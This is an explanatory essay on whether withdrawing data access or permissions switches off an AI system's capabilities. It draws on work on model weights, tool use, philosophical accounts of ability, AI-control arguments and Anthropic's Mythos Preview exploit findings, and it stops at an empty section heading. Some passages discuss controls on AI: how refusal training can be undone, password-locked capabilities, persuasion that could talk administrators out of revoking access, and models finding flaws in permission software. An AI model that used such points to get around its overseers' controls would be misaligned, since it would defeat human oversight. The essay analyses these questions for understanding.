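# Can an AI system's capabilities be switched off by withdrawing access?

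## What a trained model contains and what is connected to it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies build products such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models and connect them to web search, company files, email accounts and other software. Some people hold that what such a system can do depends on the data and permissions people grant it, so withdrawing that access can switch its capabilities off. Others reply that a trained model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers set during training, and that revoking access does not change them.

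The first view, called "the enabled-abilities claim" here, has no settled name. William Davidow and Michael S. Malone came close to it in *Don't Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece on Scientific American's former blog network. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), they wanted to make AI less powerful by putting it on "an extreme diet". One way they suggested was to give people ownership of their personal data. Whether such a diet would work depends on whether a trained model still consumes anything, and that depends on how engineers build these systems.

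### How training sets the weights

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance when it makes a mistake, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

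OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's guesses are close to random early in training, but after millions of sentences it is much better at producing "right", "around" or "back".

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes a huge and varied body of text and acquires a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs. Both stages change the same parameters, called weights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models* lists the end product as a file of weights, a fairly small script that runs them, and some configuration files.

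### What the finished model works from

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat a language model as a mathematical function and count everything else as background conditions. The function takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. With θ for the weights, x for the text so far and z for the scores:

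$$z = f_\theta(x), \qquad P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

P(v | x) is the probability that token v comes next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T, the "temperature", is a setting; lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more probable. Suppose that "right", "around" and "back" score 5, 4 and 3 as the next token after OpenAI's half-sentence, and that nothing else scores high enough to matter (the numbers are invented). At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one, adds it to the end of x, and runs the calculation again for the next token.

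The function takes only the weights and the text so far as inputs, not the training data. OpenAI likewise wrote in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that the model has no access to its training data once training is over.

Models memorise some of their training text, though not all of it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gave models the opening of a passage from a book and measured the probability that they would produce the exact continuation, using a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* as one test. OpenAI's denial, on its page about model development, that its models keep copies of any training data is therefore too strong, and OpenAI acknowledged in a 2024 post that verbatim repetition happens on rare occasions. Memorisation does not support the enabled-abilities claim, however, because a memorised passage is in the weights and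 would stay there if the developer deleted the book from its servers.

Ordinary use does not change the weights either. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the model file stays fixed once a server has loaded it, and that every server runs the same file. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, the product has usually saved some text and added it to the model's input.

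That text, called the context, consists of the user's question, the conversation so far, and whatever else the product supplies. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes the knowledge in the context from the knowledge that training embeds in the weights. *KScope* (2025) tested nine models on four sets of questions, first from the weights alone and then with a supporting document. With the document, every model was consistently correct on a larger share of questions in every set, although in some cases the document seemed to confuse the model into guessing. Augenstein also notes that models often ignore a document that contradicts what they learned in training.

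### What surrounds the weights in a working product

A model on its own turns text into more text. The software around it provides the rest of a product's functions, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

The arrangement matters most for agents, systems in which a model chooses its own steps towards a goal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines what files and websites the agent can reach. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software between a model's output and its effects on the world, including permission checks and credentials.

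Instructions are the simplest part. The company running a product places text before the user's first message to describe the model's job and what it should avoid. Some products also load files of working procedures into the context. Liu observes that these files hold know-how that developers would otherwise have to train into the weights, and that an organisation can change an agent's behaviour by editing a file. This gives real support to the enabled-abilities claim, because if an agent follows a firm's refund procedure only because a file describes it, deleting the file takes the procedure away. Retrieved documents work in much the same way. Search software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context.

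A tool is a piece of software that the model can request but cannot run. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the exchange goes like this:

1. The product sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, with the form each request must take.
2. The model outputs a structured request, which names a tool and fills in the details.
3. Other software runs the operation, such as a database query or a web search.
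4. The result goes back into the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request.

The division between a model and its tools is blurred because skill in using a tool can be in the weights, where it remains after the tool is disconnected. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful examples of using certain standard tools, including one for running shell commands and one for editing files, and Claude uses these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

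Many tools also need credentials, which work like a key or a pass. Google's guide to its authorisation system describes the usual pattern. An application requests particular permissions and, if the account holder agrees, Google's server issues an access token, a string of characters that the application must send with each request. The token covers only what the account holder agreed to, so a token for a calendar cannot be used to read the contacts list. It also expires after a limited time.

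Some safeguards are separate from the weights, while others are built into them through training. A filter is separate software that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it and blocks some of it. An operator can switch a filter off without changing the model. A developer can also train a model to refuse some requests, as OpenAI does for requests for private information about people. Copies of the weights keep this trained refusal, at least until someone trains them again.

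Liu cites a result in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, solved 48.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, when used directly. When developers wrapped the model in a loop of repeated attempts, the figure rose to 95.1%. Removing the loop would remove the gain, but the model could still solve 48.1% of the problems on its own.

### Who controls access, and when

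"Access" covers several quite different things in this dispute, and people in different positions control them.

Training-data access concerns which data a developer trains a model on. The developer decides this before and during training, but publishers and users have some say. A web publisher can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt, which works only if crawler operators choose to honour it. Users of ChatGPT's free and Plus versions can decide in their settings whether their conversations help to improve future models. OpenAI acknowledges that publishers' opt-outs are incomplete, because other people quote and repost material on sites its creator does not control. OpenAI takes publishers' signals into account each time it trains a new model, so a refusal today affects later models but not the one already in use.

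Run-time access is the data, tools and accounts a system can reach while it is working. The company that runs the product, the people whose accounts it uses, and their employers' administrators share control over this access. Control can extend to individual actions. In Anthropic's Claude apps, for example, a user can always allow an action, require approval each time, or block it. Users can revoke the consent they gave an application at any time, according to Google's *How user authorization works*. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) explains that the application's next call with the revoked token produces an error.

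Both kinds of control can apply to the same newspaper article. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search function. A publisher that blocks GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot keeps its site out of GPTBot's training crawl while still letting ChatGPT find its articles when users search. Material that customers supply at run time may also be used for training later, because, as Willison warns, many providers' terms let them use customers' inputs to improve their models.

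Access to a model means being able to send it requests or having a copy of its weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide who gets an account and can close accounts later. If it releases open weights, which anyone can download, it gives up most of that control because people can run their copies without the developer's permission.

### One assistant, three requests

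Suppose a firm has connected an assistant to its shared drive and Gmail accounts. An employee asks for the chemical formula of ammonia, then for the firm's March freight costs, and then tells the assistant to email the figure to the finance director.

The formula, NH₃, comes from the weights. It appears in many textbooks and web pages, and Anthropic's documentation lists general-knowledge questions among the cases where a model needs no tool. The model could still answer if the drive, the mail and the web were disconnected, or if every chemistry publisher barred training crawlers tomorrow. The firm could close the employee's account with the assistant, but that would stop the answer only for that employee.

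The freight figure, by contrast, is in a private spreadsheet that the developer never trained on, so the model can use it only if it enters the context. The employee can paste it in, or the model can output a request to search the drive, which other software will run if the employee's credentials cover that folder. The model still uses its weights to process the data, perhaps to recognise that a column headed "carriage" means freight, or to add up the weekly totals. But if the administrator closes the folder, the model has no source for the figure. It may report that it cannot find one, or it may produce a plausible wrong number, since current systems still sometimes give false information.

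The model can write the email using its weights and the figure now in its context, but sending it requires a tool and a permission. Google's Gmail documentation lists separate permissions for viewing and sending messages, and an application may hold one without the other. The model outputs a request with the recipient and the text. The assistant's software checks whether the employee has to approve the request, then passes it to Gmail with the access token. Gmail sends the message if the token covers sending. If the employee granted only permission to read, or has revoked the token, the request fails. The employee can still copy the finished draft from the screen into an ordinary mail program and send it.

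## Ability, opportunity and permission

A pianist on a train can play the piano, because she learned years ago and has not forgotten. In another sense she cannot play it, because there is no piano on the train. Philosophers account for both statements by saying that she has the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability, which also requires that everything needed for playing be in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a tennis player who has hit many serves but now has no racquet and is miles from a court.

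The pianist lacks an opportunity. For an AI system, an opportunity means the circumstances, such as tools, data and connections, that it needs to use a capability on a given occasion.

Permission is different from both ability and opportunity. Suppose the pianist gets off at a station that has a piano and a notice forbidding passengers to touch it. She has the ability and the opportunity, and she can still play as well as ever. If the staff lock the lid, she loses the opportunity too. For an AI system, a permission is a rule about what it may read or do, enforced by other software or by people. Refusing permission therefore stops a system only if the enforcement works, which it does by removing an opportunity. When Gmail rejects a message because the assistant's token covers only reading, it removes the opportunity to send, as locking the lid removes the opportunity to play. A line in the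 prompt telling the assistant to stay out of the payroll folder is more like the notice, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a related distinction, between narrow and wide abilities, that suits software even better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's narrow abilities depend only on their internal make-up, so exact duplicates would share them. Wide abilities also depend on the surroundings. Models, unlike people, are routinely duplicated exactly, since every server runs the same file. If an engineer connects one copy to the web but not another, the two have the same narrow abilities and different wide ones. The enabled-abilities claim is plainly true of many wide abilities, but the dispute is about the narrow ones.

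Kittle (2023), in *On General and Non‐General Abilities*, distinguishes two senses in which an ability can be "general". In the first, someone can have the ability without an opportunity to use it. In the second, the ability covers a wide range of circumstances. A pianist who can play only on her own instrument, in an empty room, has a general ability in the first sense, because she still has it when she is on a train, away from her piano. In the second sense, her ability is very limited.

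### What it means for a model to "try"

A long philosophical tradition holds that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. There are well-known counterexamples. A good golfer who misses an easy putt did try to make it, though she had the ability to. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one from the bowl if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one.

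Applying the conditional to a model raises a further problem, because it is unclear what trying would be for a piece of software. The Stanford entry reserves the word "ability" for agents. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents, and observe that people already talk about the abilities of things that are not, as when they say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. Their proposal is that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried", and they give "tried" a technical meaning. A model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. In rough symbols, with M for the model, φ for the task and B for the background conditions (the prompt, the settings and the surrounding software):

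$$M \text{ can } \varphi \iff \text{for some } B,\ P(\text{success at } \varphi \mid M \text{ tries to } \varphi,\ B) \text{ is high}$$

How high depends on the task. For producing hate speech, a single success may be one too many.

To find out whether a model is trying to do a task, Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input and watching the output. If the task is addition and the question is "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" would give the correct answer, but it would also print 57 for 24 + 34, so its answer is no evidence that it can add. Memorised test answers create the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, which makes a high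 score on that set weak evidence of causal reasoning.

The definition changes how a tester should read a poor score. In an invented example, a model is given 200 addition problems. It responds to 150 of them by writing about the history of arithmetic and tries to add in the other 50, getting 48 right. Its raw score is 24%, but it succeeds on 96% of the problems it tries. The tester should discard the 150 off-topic responses and then try other prompts, because 50 attempts out of 200 give little basis for a conclusion. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one reasonable set of conditions.

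The input-changing test has limits, which its inventors admit. In translation, almost any change to the sentence changes the task, so there may be no harmless rewording to try. Two different processes inside a model can also produce identical behaviour, so a researcher may have to examine the model's internal calculations to tell which one is at work. For the dispute about access, the phrase "for some B" is the important part of the definition, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may still have the capability if it can succeed under another.

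### Where the model ends

All this depends on what counts as the model and what counts as its conditions. Harding and Sharadin equate the model with the function its weights compute, and leave even the filters and hidden instructions outside it. They do so partly because people who discuss what GPT-4 can do rarely mean GPT-4 on one particular set of chips, and partly because evaluators vary the model's surroundings to learn about what stays constant.

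They say that what counts as part of the model is largely a matter of convention. Their rule is that anything that stays fixed across every evaluation may count. They add that when the surrounding software becomes very elaborate, it may make sense to call the result a new model.

Someone could therefore treat the whole product as the system, and for some purposes should. A hospital buying an assistant needs to know what the assistant will do with the hospital's records and settings, and it cannot learn this by testing the weights alone. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with the notion of an ability specific to one deployment. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would lack the harmful ability, though the model alone would still have it. Philosophers call this masking, and the Stanford entry's example is a crystal glass stuffed with packaging, which is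 still fragile although it would not break if struck.

The drawback of the wider boundary is that the product's capabilities change whenever anyone edits a setting. Disconnecting a browser removes a capability, and so does deleting a paragraph of instructions. The enabled-abilities claim then becomes true by definition, and it no longer helps with the case that worries its critics, in which somebody puts the same weights into a different product. If the boundary is around the product, the loop of repeated attempts that nearly doubled GPT-3.5's coding score created a system with different capabilities. If it is around the function, there was one model under two sets of conditions, and anyone who has that model can build the loop again.

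A third kind of claim is about what users can do with a model. Harding and Sharadin note that "inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using M" might be true even if M could not create malware alone. Closing a programmer's account may make that claim false for her, but it doesn't change the function that M's weights compute.

### "Capability" in computer security

Computer security has a much older use of the word "capability". The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use an object. The ticket is a small piece of data that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it, such as reading a file but not writing to it. The access tokens that Google issues to applications serve a similar purpose. The paper's glossary also defines "revoke"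 as taking away access that someone previously had.

The two meanings of "capability" can make an invalid argument sound convincing. People grant capabilities to software and can revoke them. Writing malware is one of this model's capabilities. So people can revoke it. The first premise is true if it means that people can cut off the access a ticket gives, and the second if it means that this model would reliably succeed at writing malware if it tried. But being able to cut off a model's access does not show that people can make it worse at writing malware.

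Permission and skill are easy to confuse because a working agent has both. An email assistant has permission to access the mailbox and can summarise messages, and an engineer might call either one a capability. If the engineer revokes the permission and reports "We removed its email capability", that is accurate about the permission but doesn't tell us whether the assistant can still summarise messages.

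Even in security, revocation can be indirect. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, concede that nobody can literally take a ticket back from its holder in the systems they discuss, but they explain how to cut off the access it gives. Alice gives Bob a ticket for a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to the resource, instead of a ticket for the resource itself. She keeps control of the forwarder and can tell it to stop forwarding. Bob then still has his ticket but can no longer use it to reach the resource.

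Withdrawing access makes a ticket useless, because access is all a ticket provides, but it does not remove a skill. A pianist locked out of one piano can still play another, and a model cut off from one firm's mailbox can still summarise any letter that someone pastes into its context.

### Latent and absent capabilities

A model may have a capability that nobody sees in ordinary use. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent when prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent when the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means adding numbers to a model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing its weights.

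Their experiments show how large a latent capability can be. They took two open-weight Qwen models, with about 14 billion and 7 billion weights. They ran the larger one with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They averaged this difference over a set of questions, used a linear formula to convert it to the smaller model's internal format, and added the result at every layer as the smaller model worked. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training or a prompt to reason step by step. A post-trained version of the smaller model scored 18.2% with such a prompt.

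Probably not much of the skill came from the larger model. The researchers added the same adjustment for every problem, so it could not have contained the solutions. They also found that the method's success depended on what the receiving model had learned in pre-training. The steered model scored only 20.1%, failing on about four problems in five. The result shows that the model had a latent capability to solve some of these problems, but it is not evidence that the model could solve the rest.

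Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability as present only when a model performs above some baseline on average across many prompts, whereas Harding and Sharadin require only one suitable set of conditions. Under the latter definition, a model already has any capability that prompting can bring out. Steering is less clear-cut because it alters the calculation itself, and on a strict reading the steered model is a different function from the original.

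Harding and Sharadin face the same problem with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They treat the fine-tuned model as a new one, but argue that reliable success after very little further training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability. They think fine-tuning differs from training only in degree. The line between a latent capability and an absent one is therefore also a matter of degree, and they suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the computing power it takes.

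### Four cases

A model with no web browser can't give a user this morning's headlines, because they aren't in its weights and it has no opportunity to look them up. If it has learned to write good search queries and pick the relevant lines out of the results, it still has that skill and will succeed once someone connects a browser. If an administrator removed the browser by withdrawing permission, the model lost the opportunity but is as capable as before.

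A model trained to refuse may have every tool it needs to produce hate speech and still not produce any when a user asks, because it doesn't try. Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training makes trying much rarer but mostly leaves alone the conditional "if it tries, it succeeds". They point out that further training easily undoes the effect and that cleverly written prompts get around it.

Their account has trouble with a model that always refuses to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. The conditional might still hold, which would mean that the model can produce hate speech, yet most people would say that training had removed the ability. Lehrer's example of the man and the red sweets raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin mention that the account might be repaired by requiring the attempt to be "practically available" to the model, meaning that the model gives some real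 probability to outputs that would count as an attempt. Perfect refusal would then remove the capability. No known training method produces perfect refusal, so they treat the case as hypothetical.

Suppose next that a developer has trained a model to answer chemistry questions only when the prompt contains a password. A user without the password gets nothing useful, but the model still has the capability, because it reliably succeeds when the prompt contains the password. In Kittle's terms, the ability is general, since the model has it even when nobody supplies the password, but it covers a narrow range of circumstances.

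The password resembles a security ticket, but the check is part of the model's weights rather than a separate server whose rules the owner can quickly change. If the password leaks, the developer therefore cannot cancel it in copies of the model that other people hold.

The last model fails because it saw no chemistry in training, not because of a password, a browser setting or a refusal to try. It attempts the questions and gets them wrong under every prompt that does not supply the chemistry. It lacks the capability and would need training to acquire it.

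A user could, however, paste a chemistry textbook into the context. If the book contains the exact answers, the model may only be copying them, and the test for trying will reveal this, as it did with the model that printed 57 on request. If the model works out answers that the book does not state, it has shown a real capability to learn from a text and apply what it learns. The weights hold that capability but not the chemistry, so the model can no longer answer the questions once the user removes the book.

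## The argument that capabilities are enabled by people

A user who pastes a chemistry textbook into a chatbot and later takes it out has switched something off by withdrawing access. The enabled-abilities claim generalises from cases like this. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. What an AI system does depends on data access and permissions that people grant.
2. Whatever depends on granted access stops when people withdraw that access.
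3. People keep the power to withdraw it.

The conclusion is that people can switch an AI system's capabilities off through access controls.

The steps work well for the firm's assistant and its freight costs, because the figure depends on a folder that the administrator can close. But the conclusion follows in general only if "depends on" means the same in premises 1 and 2. What a system does must also be the same as what it is capable of, because premise 1 mentions only what systems do, and the conclusion mentions only their capabilities. The published versions of the argument are more modest, and some avoid these problems.

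### Starving a system of personal data

Davidow and Malone's article appeared on Scientific American's site on 4 May 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They worried mainly about software that profiles people. They described "algorithmic prisons", in which a system uses someone's record to determine whether an employer reads her CV, what she pays for car insurance or how closely the police watch her, often without her knowledge.

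They proposed keeping each person's data with a trusted custodian, such as the credit-reporting company Equifax, and letting that person decide who sees it. In Scientific American, they explained that a loan applicant would release the relevant records to a lender, which could use them only for that application. Facebook would get only the data its service needed, and a government agency would need a search warrant. They argued that systems that could not get personal information would "necessarily" become less intrusive and less powerful.

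A small invented example shows why this could work. A lender scores applicants with a formula that it fitted to past loans:

$$\text{score} = 600 + 2 \times \text{income in thousands} - 50 \times \text{missed payments}$$

An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed one payment scores 600 + 80 − 50 = 630. If she withholds her record, the lender has nothing to put into the formula and cannot score her. If she releases it once and the lender secretly keeps a copy, the copy becomes less useful as her income and payments change. A profiling system needs fresh data about each person, so the people it profiles can limit what it does by withholding their data.

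Her refusal stops the lender from judging her, but it doesn't remove the lender's general ability to judge applicants. The lender still has the formula, so it knows how much a missed payment should count and can score the next applicant who hands over a record.

A finished language model mostly does not depend on continued access to personal data. If everyone locked up their personal data tomorrow, it could still write a cover letter or correct a program as well as before. Withholding that data before training would also make little difference to these abilities, since textbooks and published code are not private data. Davidow and Malone did not claim that their scheme would remove such abilities. They expected AI to go on producing medical advances and reducing traffic under it, and would have counted that as a success.

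Their critics doubted that people would or could withdraw the data. Eric Holloway, an engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *No, Scientific American, Don't Starve AI!* (2020) that companies and governments will go on collecting data whatever anyone invents to prevent it. He added that most people regard the harm as theoretical and like the free services they get in return. The programmer Jonathan Bartlett, quoted in Mind Matters' *At Scientific American*, asked who owns the record of a customer's dealings with a business, and whether the customer may still post a bad review if the business may not sell that record. Both are practical objections to premise 3, and a law might partly answer them.

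Holloway also held a version of premise 1. He argued that only human minds can create information and that AI therefore needs people. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, which looks like a counterexample. He could answer that those models learned from people. Even if he is right, it follows only that a model needs people in order to learn.

### Control between capability and power

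Other versions of the argument concern permissions. In a 2026 opinion piece on PJ Media, a conservative American site, the author argues that an AI agent that schedules meetings does not need access to payroll, just as a payroll clerk does not need access to the engineering systems. The author wants companies to give agents narrow permissions that are easy to revoke, and writes, "Capability is one thing. Authority is another." If the two are distinct, revoking an agent's authority need not make it less capable.

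The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) build a theory on a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. As they describe it, the usual fear about advanced AI is that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that people will then lose control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather stop capability from turning into power.

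For this they borrow methods from other fields, including least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They also propose monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse what a system has done. A model under all these controls could be as skilled as one without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of trying to make the model harmless. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. The attacker may use a model to gather details from social media and write a persuasive message to each target. When a model is asked for a persuasive email, it has no information that shows whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training instead.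 They add that if developers made models useless at finding software flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool while determined attackers trained their own models. On this view, switching off a capability may be a mistake even where it is possible.

Their confidence rests partly on two forecasts. They expect organisations to grant access gradually, after a system has proved reliable in less critical work. They also expect that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI, and in particular that it will not beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecast about persuasion matters for premise 3, because an administrator's power to withdraw access offers little protection if the system can talk the administrator out of using it.

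In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disputes both forecasts. The US armed forces already use AI widely, and many people let it answer their emails and messages without checking the replies. Developers racing each other also have a reason to tolerate errors. On persuasion, oliviahelens cites a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent.

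The examples of early access count against the forecast that organisations will be careful, though someone who grants access too soon can often take it back. The debate study is weaker evidence, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests of that kind as a poor measure of whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous.

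The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, raises a deeper disagreement in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models will be capable enough to make today's arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they are not committed to particular forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the core of their thesis as a causal framework for how AI and society affect each other.

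However, a weakness of the framework is that it treats the growth of capability and the growth of power as separate steps, with controls in between. Permission checks are software, and models can learn to find flaws in software. The better a model gets at this, the harder it is to control its power separately from its capability. Models can already find such flaws, although the self-improvement loop is still only a forecast.

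### Needing a pool to learn

A swimmer needed a pool to learn in, but she can still swim after the town drains it. A lamp depends on electricity in a different way, because it goes out as soon as the current stops.

The three-premise argument treats a learned skill, like the swimmer's, as if it needed a continuing supply, as the lamp does. Premise 1 is true of a language model's skills in the sense that the model needed data to learn them. Premise 2 is true only of things that need continued access. The argument doesn't show that a model still needs the data after it has learned the skill.

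The difference is visible in the notation used earlier for a model's calculation. With D for the training data:

$$\theta = \text{Train}(D), \qquad z = f_\theta(x)$$

The training data appear only in the first equation, so a publisher that withholds a book after training doesn't change the second. But an applicant's credit record and a firm's freight costs are part of the context, x, so premise 2 holds for them.

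Bodies and engines use up food and fuel and soon need more, but a model does not use up its training text in that way. Comparisons to food and fuel hide this difference, as when Davidow and Malone ask what AI consumes, or when Holloway, in Mind Matters, describes information as the fuel that powers AI. A model also doesn't need practice to keep its abilities, as a swimmer does, because its weights don't degrade when nobody uses them.

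Knowledge that goes out of date is a partial exception. A model that learned last year's tax rules will give worse advice each year unless it gets new material, so withholding new data does make a model less useful in fields that change quickly. But the decline is slow, and withholding data has little effect on skills such as arithmetic or writing clear English.

A defender of this argument might point out that people also provide the electricity and chips that every model needs. Cutting the power to a machine stops every use of the model on it, including the useful ones, and the model works again when the power returns. To end a capability permanently by taking away what the model needs to run, people would have to delete every copy of the weights, which would also end all the model's other capabilities.

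### Skills that nobody set out to grant

Premise 1 has its own difficulty because it uses the word "grant", and people who grant something usually know what it is. In April 2026 Anthropic described a model with skills that the company had not specifically trained it to have.

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a general-purpose language model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. They had both models try to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

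A model might do well on known flaws by remembering published solutions, so the team also had Mythos Preview look for flaws that nobody had reported. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability. It could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. In one search, a thousand runs costing less than $20,000 in total found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

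The bug is in the code that sends data over the internet. The receiving computer reports which bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Every byte has a number, and after about 4.3 billion the numbering starts again from zero. To decide which of two numbers comes first, the code subtracts one from the other and checks the sign, which works only if the numbers are less than 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) apart. The code checked where a reported range ended but not where it began, so an attacker could report a range that began about 2³¹ away from the real data. The subtraction then gave wrong results, so the code treated the same number as both before the gap and after the last byte received. It deleted the only entry on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

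Seeing this takes close reading and some arithmetic, and a programmer would need the same skills to repair it. That fits the explanation from Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, who wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and said they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview, also attributes the model's cyber capabilities to strong coding and reasoning skills.

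A DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own claim was narrower, because the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the training data included security textbooks, reports of old bugs and examples of repaired code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the data included public information from the internet, and it would be surprising if none of it concerned security. Outsiders cannot check, because the exact mix is proprietary. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that the developer got these skills without aiming for them in particular.

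A defender of premise 1 can reply that people still chose the training. The Anthropic document strongly supports this reply. Anthropic's staff selected and filtered the data and did substantial post-training. They continued training the model after early signs suggested that it would have very strong general capabilities. Before allowing widespread internal use, they held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Because testing showed a leap in cyber skills, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of partners. People could have decided differently at any of these points.

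The reply is right that people caused the skills, which did not appear independently of human decisions. But people can cause a skill without granting it. Someone who connects an application to Gmail can let it read messages but not send them. Training has no such separate permissions. Anthropic's staff wanted a model that was better at programming, and they had no setting for leaving out exploits.

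When Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, the choices that produced the model's skill had already been made, and revoking an account or a permission would not undo them. Similarly, parents who teach a child to read also enable her to read their private letters. They can lock the letters in a drawer, but they cannot take away only her ability to read those letters.

### A strong form and a weak form

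The enabled-abilities claim can therefore mean two things. In its strong form, withdrawing access ends the capability itself. In its weak form, withdrawing access prevents the capability's use. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability makes the difference exact. With M for the model, φ for the task and B for the conditions in which the model runs, the two forms say that after people withdraw access:

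$$\text{Strong: for every reasonable } B,\quad P(\text{success at } \varphi \mid M \text{ tries to } \varphi,\ B) \text{ is low}$$

$$\text{Weak: for every } B \text{ that people allow},\quad P(M \text{ does } \varphi \mid B) \text{ is low}$$

The strong form covers conditions that nobody currently allows, such as a copy of the model running on a stranger's computer with every tool connected, while the weak form covers only permitted conditions and is true only while people can enforce the limits. The weak form also leaves out the phrase "tries to", because a model that never attempts the task has not used the capability, even if it would succeed.

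Narayanan and Kapoor need only the weak form, and so does the PJ Media author. Davidow and Malone are harder to place because they wanted to make AI itself "less powerful". Their claim is close to true even in the strong form for a profiling system that has lost someone's record, as long as the task is to judge that particular person and nobody else supplies the record.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. If the testers had withheld the connection and the model had found no way around that, it could not have attacked those networks, so the weak form of the argument would have been true of the test. The strong form would still have been false, because the same model would have succeeded once somebody connected it.

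## What restricting tools and data at run time does

Organisations already rely on the weak form of the claim, that withdrawing access prevents a capability from being used. They decide which files, accounts and tools an AI agent can reach, and separate software enforces the decision. As long as the enforcement works, it restricts a highly capable model as effectively as a less capable one, and nobody has to know what the model's weights contain.

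### Granting little and taking it back

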